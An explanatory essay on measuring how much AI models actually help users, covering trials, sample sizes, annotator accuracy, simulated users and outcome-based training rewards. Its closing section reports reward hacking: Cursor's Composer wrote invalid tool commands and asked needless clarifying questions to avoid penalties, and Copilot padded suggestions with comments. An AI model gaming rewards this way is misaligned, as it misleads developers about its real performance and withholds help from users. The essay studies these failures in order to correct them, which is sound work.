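A trial needs a group without AI to show whether a chatbot helps at all, because comparing two chatbots can only show which one helps more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial that randomly assigned 34 of 68 students to use a language model. Students with the model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of those without it. The trial shows that the model helped students diagnose these cases but, despite the paper's title, it doesn't show that they reasoned better when they no longer had the model.

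Comparison groups that work without AI are becoming harder to maintain. In METR's second study, some developers left tasks unfinished when randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. METR is considering several other designs, each with a drawback. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the study would be less able to detect a difference. Giving everyone the same tasks would also help, but those tasks may not resemble the developers' real work.

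The choice of control group also affects what a result means. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the advice was better than no conversation at all. The 75.6% is also less striking because 59.5% of the control group reported following advice too.

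Asking people again later can change the conclusion. In the same trial, the advice temporarily lowered well-being, so a survey taken only on the day would have made it look harmful. But general well-being is an indirect measure of helpfulness. Good career advice might take a year to help and have little effect on how someone feels after three weeks.

The natural test of help with learning is what students can do later without it. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared undergraduate statistics students who used a model with guidance, used one freely or used none. It found no significant differences between the groups on practice exercises. On a quiz without help, the guided group scored 23 points higher than the group without a model (95% interval, 5 to 39) and 16 points higher than the unrestricted group (roughly 0 to 33). On the final exam, it scored about 14 points higher than each of the other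 groups, but both intervals included zero. The researchers had grouped students by how they actually used the model, so more diligent students may have ended up in the guided group.

Software can also record whether users keep what they accepted. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first built its coding assistant, Copilot, to get programmers to accept as many suggestions as possible. It then realized this could favor many short, simple suggestions.

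Suppose one model makes ten suggestions of five characters each, and the programmer accepts and keeps them all. Another makes ten suggestions of 100 characters each. She accepts three and later deletes one of those. The first model has the higher acceptance rate (100% against 30%), but the second leaves 200 characters in her code and the first only 50. GitHub now also counts these "accepted-and-retained characters", and reports that its newer model raised the count by 20%.

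Even this measure can mislead. Longer suggestions add more characters whether or not the code needs them. Programmers may also keep a bug because they haven't noticed it, just as a tenant might send every word of a letter that fails. The new model also responded faster, which may have contributed to the gain.

### When good answers don't help the people who use them

A medical trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that developers can't measure helpfulness just by checking whether a model's answers are correct. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarizes the trial, in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, some with one of three language models and some without. The models did well when tested alone. But people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and worse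 at identifying the relevant conditions.

Bean and colleagues found that users and models exchanged incomplete information, and that users had trouble using the models' suggestions. Losses at each stage can compound. Suppose users mention the decisive symptom 60% of the time, the model names the right condition in 95% of those cases, and users act on a correct suggestion 70% of the time. If the model never identifies the condition without that symptom, about 40% of users (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.70) end up with the right answer.

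A test that gives the model the full case would report 95%. Raising that to 100% would help only another 2% of users. If the model instead asked better questions, so that 90% of users mentioned the symptom, the share who ended up with the right answer would rise from 40% to 60%. Annotators who compared replies to a complete case description would miss this too. (These numbers are invented.)

Experts can have similar trouble. The same summary describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Participants in Bean's trial made decisions about imaginary illnesses, and someone in real pain might describe her symptoms more fully. The rheumatology students did much better with a model, so these failures aren't inevitable. Only a trial with users can show which result a particular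 product will produce.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 60% of tenants get their deposits back with the current model and 65% would with a new one. To compare two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The usual standard allows a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, which sets the first $z$ at 1.96. It also requires an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which sets the second at 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.85, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675, and the denominator is 0.0025. Each group therefore needs about 1,470 people, or 2,940 in total.

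Detecting small effects takes disproportionately large samples. Detecting a rise from 60% to 62.5% would take about 6,000 people per group. A difference as large as the one among the rheumatology students would take only about 15 independent results per group.

Comparisons are much cheaper. It takes about 780 judgments to detect that annotators prefer the new model's reply 55% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with no preference. At five minutes each and $20 an hour, those judgments would cost about $1,300. At $10 per person, 2,940 people would cost $29,400, before the cost of follow-up.

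Both effects are 5 points, but they aren't equivalent. A rise from 60% to 65% means that five more tenants in every hundred get their money back, while a 55% win rate shows only how often people preferred the new model's letters. The new model might win 90% of comparisons just by adding a nicer greeting, without helping any more tenants recover their deposits. It might also win only 50% but help many more tenants, if it sometimes added bank details that annotators overlooked.

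The price advantage also shrinks if annotators are poor judges. Suppose the new model's reply is more helpful in 55% of pairs, and annotators pick the more helpful reply with probability $a$. If their mistakes favor neither model, the number of judgments needed is about $785/(2a-1)^2$.

| How often annotators pick the more helpful reply | New model's win rate | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.0% | about 780 |
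| 84% | 53.4% | about 1,700 |
| 58% | 50.8% | about 31,000 |
| 50% | 50.0% | no number is enough |

In Planorama, a rough correction for noise suggested that the votes were 58% accurate. At that accuracy, the judgments would cost over $50,000, more than the trial.

#### Getting more from fewer people

Trials can use fewer participants by having each person work under several conditions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used this design with 101 physicians, who each gave six responses, for a total of 202 in each of three conditions. Differences in skill between physicians largely cancelled out. The design doesn't suit studies of learning, because what a student learns with a chatbot stays with her when she works without it.

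Participants don't always follow their random assignment. If only half of those offered a chatbot use it, the average effect is halved and the trial needs about four times as many people to detect it. The physician study therefore analyzed the data both by assigned condition and by whether people had used AI. The second analysis can show a stronger effect, but people who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

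Predictions can also reduce noise. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch used language models to turn information such as text into numbers that help predict participants' results, or to predict the results directly. They then adjusted for the predicted results in the analysis. This improved precision in three case studies, mostly by turning text and similar information into numbers. In principle, adjusting for predictions that correlate with results at 0.5 removes about a quarter of the variance, which would cut the 1,470 tenants per group to about 1,100. Random assignment protects the comparison even if the predictions are poor.

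Researchers can also record partial progress. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), beginners attempted laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. On three of the tasks, too few people finished for the researchers to compare subgroups, but they could still count the steps each participant had completed. Participants with the model got further. Partial progress is a weaker result than success, though, because a tenant whose landlord has answered her letter still doesn't have her money.

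### Results that are hard to observe or agree on

Many results arrive too late to guide development. Luettgau's 2025 paper tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. By the time researchers know whether a model's career advice worked, its developer may have replaced the model several times.

Serious harms can be too rare for a trial to measure, and researchers can't ethically expose people to them. Luettgau's team filtered the chatbot's messages before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply, which is too few to measure any but the largest effects.

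#### Deciding what caused the result

Randomly assigning models to tenants can show that one model leads to more recovered deposits, but not which of a chatbot's twenty replies persuaded a landlord to pay. Training has to reward particular replies. Some tenants will also have asked a friend or a second chatbot for help.

Even simple measures such as time can be ambiguous. Developers in METR's second study often worked on something else while an AI agent finished a task, and some found it hard to report how long the task had taken.

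#### Privacy

To learn whether a tenant got her deposit back, a developer has to contact her or read what she writes later. Paid studies can ask for permission. Akbulut and colleagues collected personal information for their trial of relationship advice, measured whether participants regretted disclosing it, and let them ask afterwards to have it permanently deleted. A company that followed up only with willing users would get a selective sample, but following up with everyone would mean collecting sensitive information from people who never agreed to take part in research. This makes privacy a particular obstacle to measuring the results of personal advice, where results may matter most.

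#### No agreed result, or someone else's

For some requests, nobody can define success in advance. There is no set measure of a good eulogy, and if two people ask how to think about a religious doubt, one may hope to keep their faith and the other to leave it. A developer can still measure whether these users felt better or changed their minds, but has no neutral basis for deciding which change counts as help.

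Success for the user can also harm someone else. The tenant burned her landlord's worktop. If a letter that hides the damage gets her full deposit back, it will score higher than an honest one on a measure based on money recovered.

Researchers can look for such effects by measuring results for people other than the user. A reviewer may like a model because it saves her time, for example, but her review also affects the paper's author. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers at ICML, a machine learning conference, to a conservative policy on using language models and 912 to a permissive one, then tracked what happened to the papers. For 940 papers that had reviewers under both policies, it compared the reviews' scores, length and quality.

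### The case for keeping preferences

Preference data can cover nearly anything people ask, while outcome studies tend to cover a narrow set of tasks, such as ten medical scenarios or the 17 coding tasks that Mozannar and colleagues designed. A developer who trusted only outcome studies would know little about how well a model helps with other requests, such as writing a wedding speech. Annotators can quickly compare two wedding speeches, and their reactions are reasonable evidence because a wedding speech is largely meant for guests to enjoy.

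Measuring helpfulness by results also raises a moral objection. Somebody has to choose which results count, and if the developer chooses, it may impose its own idea of a good life. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to maximize what users can later do unaided. That would suit many schools, but an accountant who wants a spreadsheet formula, and has no wish to learn how to write one, would get only hints. She could reasonably complain that the company had overruled her.

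The objection is much stronger when it concerns what people want to achieve than when it concerns how to achieve it. The tenant decides whether she cares more about the money or her landlord's goodwill. But if she picks the formal letter because she expects it to get her money back, she is making a prediction that could be wrong. Training a model to write letters that work would help her get what she has chosen.

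A developer could therefore measure results against what users say they want. When an immediate wish may conflict with a later interest, the developer could share the evidence and let the user decide. A student might learn that others who used ChatGPT for practice did worse on the test, and still decide that tonight she just wants to finish. This approach works less well for children, and it doesn't protect the landlord.

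Later approval isn't a perfect safeguard either. Akbulut and colleagues cite research showing that recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos, can shape users' preferences over time instead of adapting to them. If months of using a chatbot change what a person values, her later satisfaction may partly reflect the chatbot's influence.

### Combining cheap and costly measures

A developer can collect ratings for every conversation and results for a random sample, then use the sample to correct the ratings. Suppose annotators predict how likely each of $N$ letters is to work, and the developer learns what happened to $n$ of them. The corrected success rate is

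$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(V_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the predicted chance of success, and $V$ is 1 if the letter worked and 0 if it didn't. If annotators predict an average of 70% for all 10,000 letters and 71% for a sample of 500, but only 58% of the sample worked, the corrected estimate is 70 − (71 − 58) = 57%.

The developer has to estimate the correction separately for each model. A new model may have learned to impress annotators without recovering more deposits, so its ratings could be 20 points too high instead of 13. Calibration also reduces the number of results needed most when annotators' ratings track results closely. With a correlation of 0.1, the ratings remove only about 1% of the variance, and the developer needs almost as many results as without calibration.

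Developers can also concentrate expensive measurement on the cases that most need it, such as medical questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 90,000 routine requests and 10,000 serious ones. The developer follows up 900 of the routine requests and finds that 90% went well, then follows up 1,000 of the serious ones and finds that 50% did. Pooling the two samples gives a success rate of 69%. Weighting each type by its share of all requests gives the correct rate, 86%.

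Routing works only as well as the rule for choosing cases. A developer who followed up only the replies that annotators disagreed about would miss the formal letter, because nearly all the annotators liked it. Some of the budget should therefore go to randomly chosen cases that nobody finds suspicious.

#### Simulated users

Simulated users are cheaper still, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested them against 909 annotated conversations about math tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and message style performed best, and their ratings of assistants correlated with people's at about 0.7. That supports using them to predict people's ratings, but if people overrate an AI tutor that gives away the answers, an accurate simulator will too.

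Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. An AI agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. That is nearly twice the 5-point improvement in the tenant example. The simulations underestimated agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer who relied on them could choose a model that serves those users badly.

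### Rewards that look ahead

Simulations can also give a model credit for what a reply leads to later in a conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that rewarding each reply by itself discourages clarifying questions, because a question looks less useful than an answer. Their method scores a reply $m$ by its expected result over possible continuations $f$ of the conversation so far, $t$:

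$$\text{MR}(m \mid t, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid t, m)}\left[R^*(t, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

Given the user's goal $g$, $R^*$ combines task success with the user's experience. A language model simulates the user for the next few turns, and another model rates how engaging the conversation is. Long conversations lose points because users have to read them.

In one example, a user requests a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code straight away, but the code also makes changes the user didn't request, such as removing common words. Another reply is a question about what the user needs. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness rated the first reply higher because it looked more complete, although it was wrong. When the reward also covered the next two or three turns of the conversation, the question scored much higher because it led to a program that worked.

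Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way and compared it with the original, which they tested with and without an instruction to ask questions.

| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained to look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with a reference article | 32.2% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| Code: programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Math: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

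The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is an average of relative improvements over the better of the two baselines. In absolute terms, the gains are 2 to 4 percentage points.

The trained model also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate test, it asked on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

The researchers then had 201 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of the three models. With the trained model, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. The results are encouraging, but the researchers didn't check whether readers liked the stories or whether the personal statements got anyone into college. Some participants complained that the model had asked for information they had already given.

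Looking ahead therefore fixes only part of the problem, because the simulation stops at the end of the conversation, whereas the hindsight simulations of shopping continued to the outcome. Training on documents, code and math also relied on reference answers, which don't exist for a request like the tenant's. Still, a model that had learned to ask questions might at least find out whether the landlord has her bank details.

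### Results as a training signal

By 2026, at least one company was training a commercial model on what users did after receiving its help. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor turns users' responses to Composer, its coding model, into rewards. The company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, and it tests each version for unexpected declines before release.

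In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses were also 10.3% faster, so some of the drop in complaints may have come from speed. Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches of data to see any progress because the signal is noisy.

Composer also learned ways to earn rewards without helping. The team at first discarded examples in which the model tried to use a tool, such as one for reading files, but wrote an invalid command. Composer learned to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

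The model also exploited the reward by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The number of edits began to fall, and the team changed the reward. In Wu's experiment, by contrast, questions were rewarded because they led to better programs. A developer who counted questions couldn't tell whether the model was asking them to avoid penalties or to write better programs.

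GitHub had a similar problem while training Copilot. An early version favored longer suggestions and padded them with comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments. GitHub says it rewards code quality, relevance and helpfulness during training, then compares finished models by how many of the suggested characters users keep. It releases a new model only if the improvements also appear with real users.

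Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice when a model doesn't help. That is plausible for broken commands and missing edits, but less so for a hidden security flaw, which could stay in the code for months while the model's work counts as a success.

Coding suits this kind of training because the editor records what users do next without having to ask them. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. A chatbot that drafts a tenant's letter to a landlord has no record of what the landlord did unless the tenant comes back and reports it.
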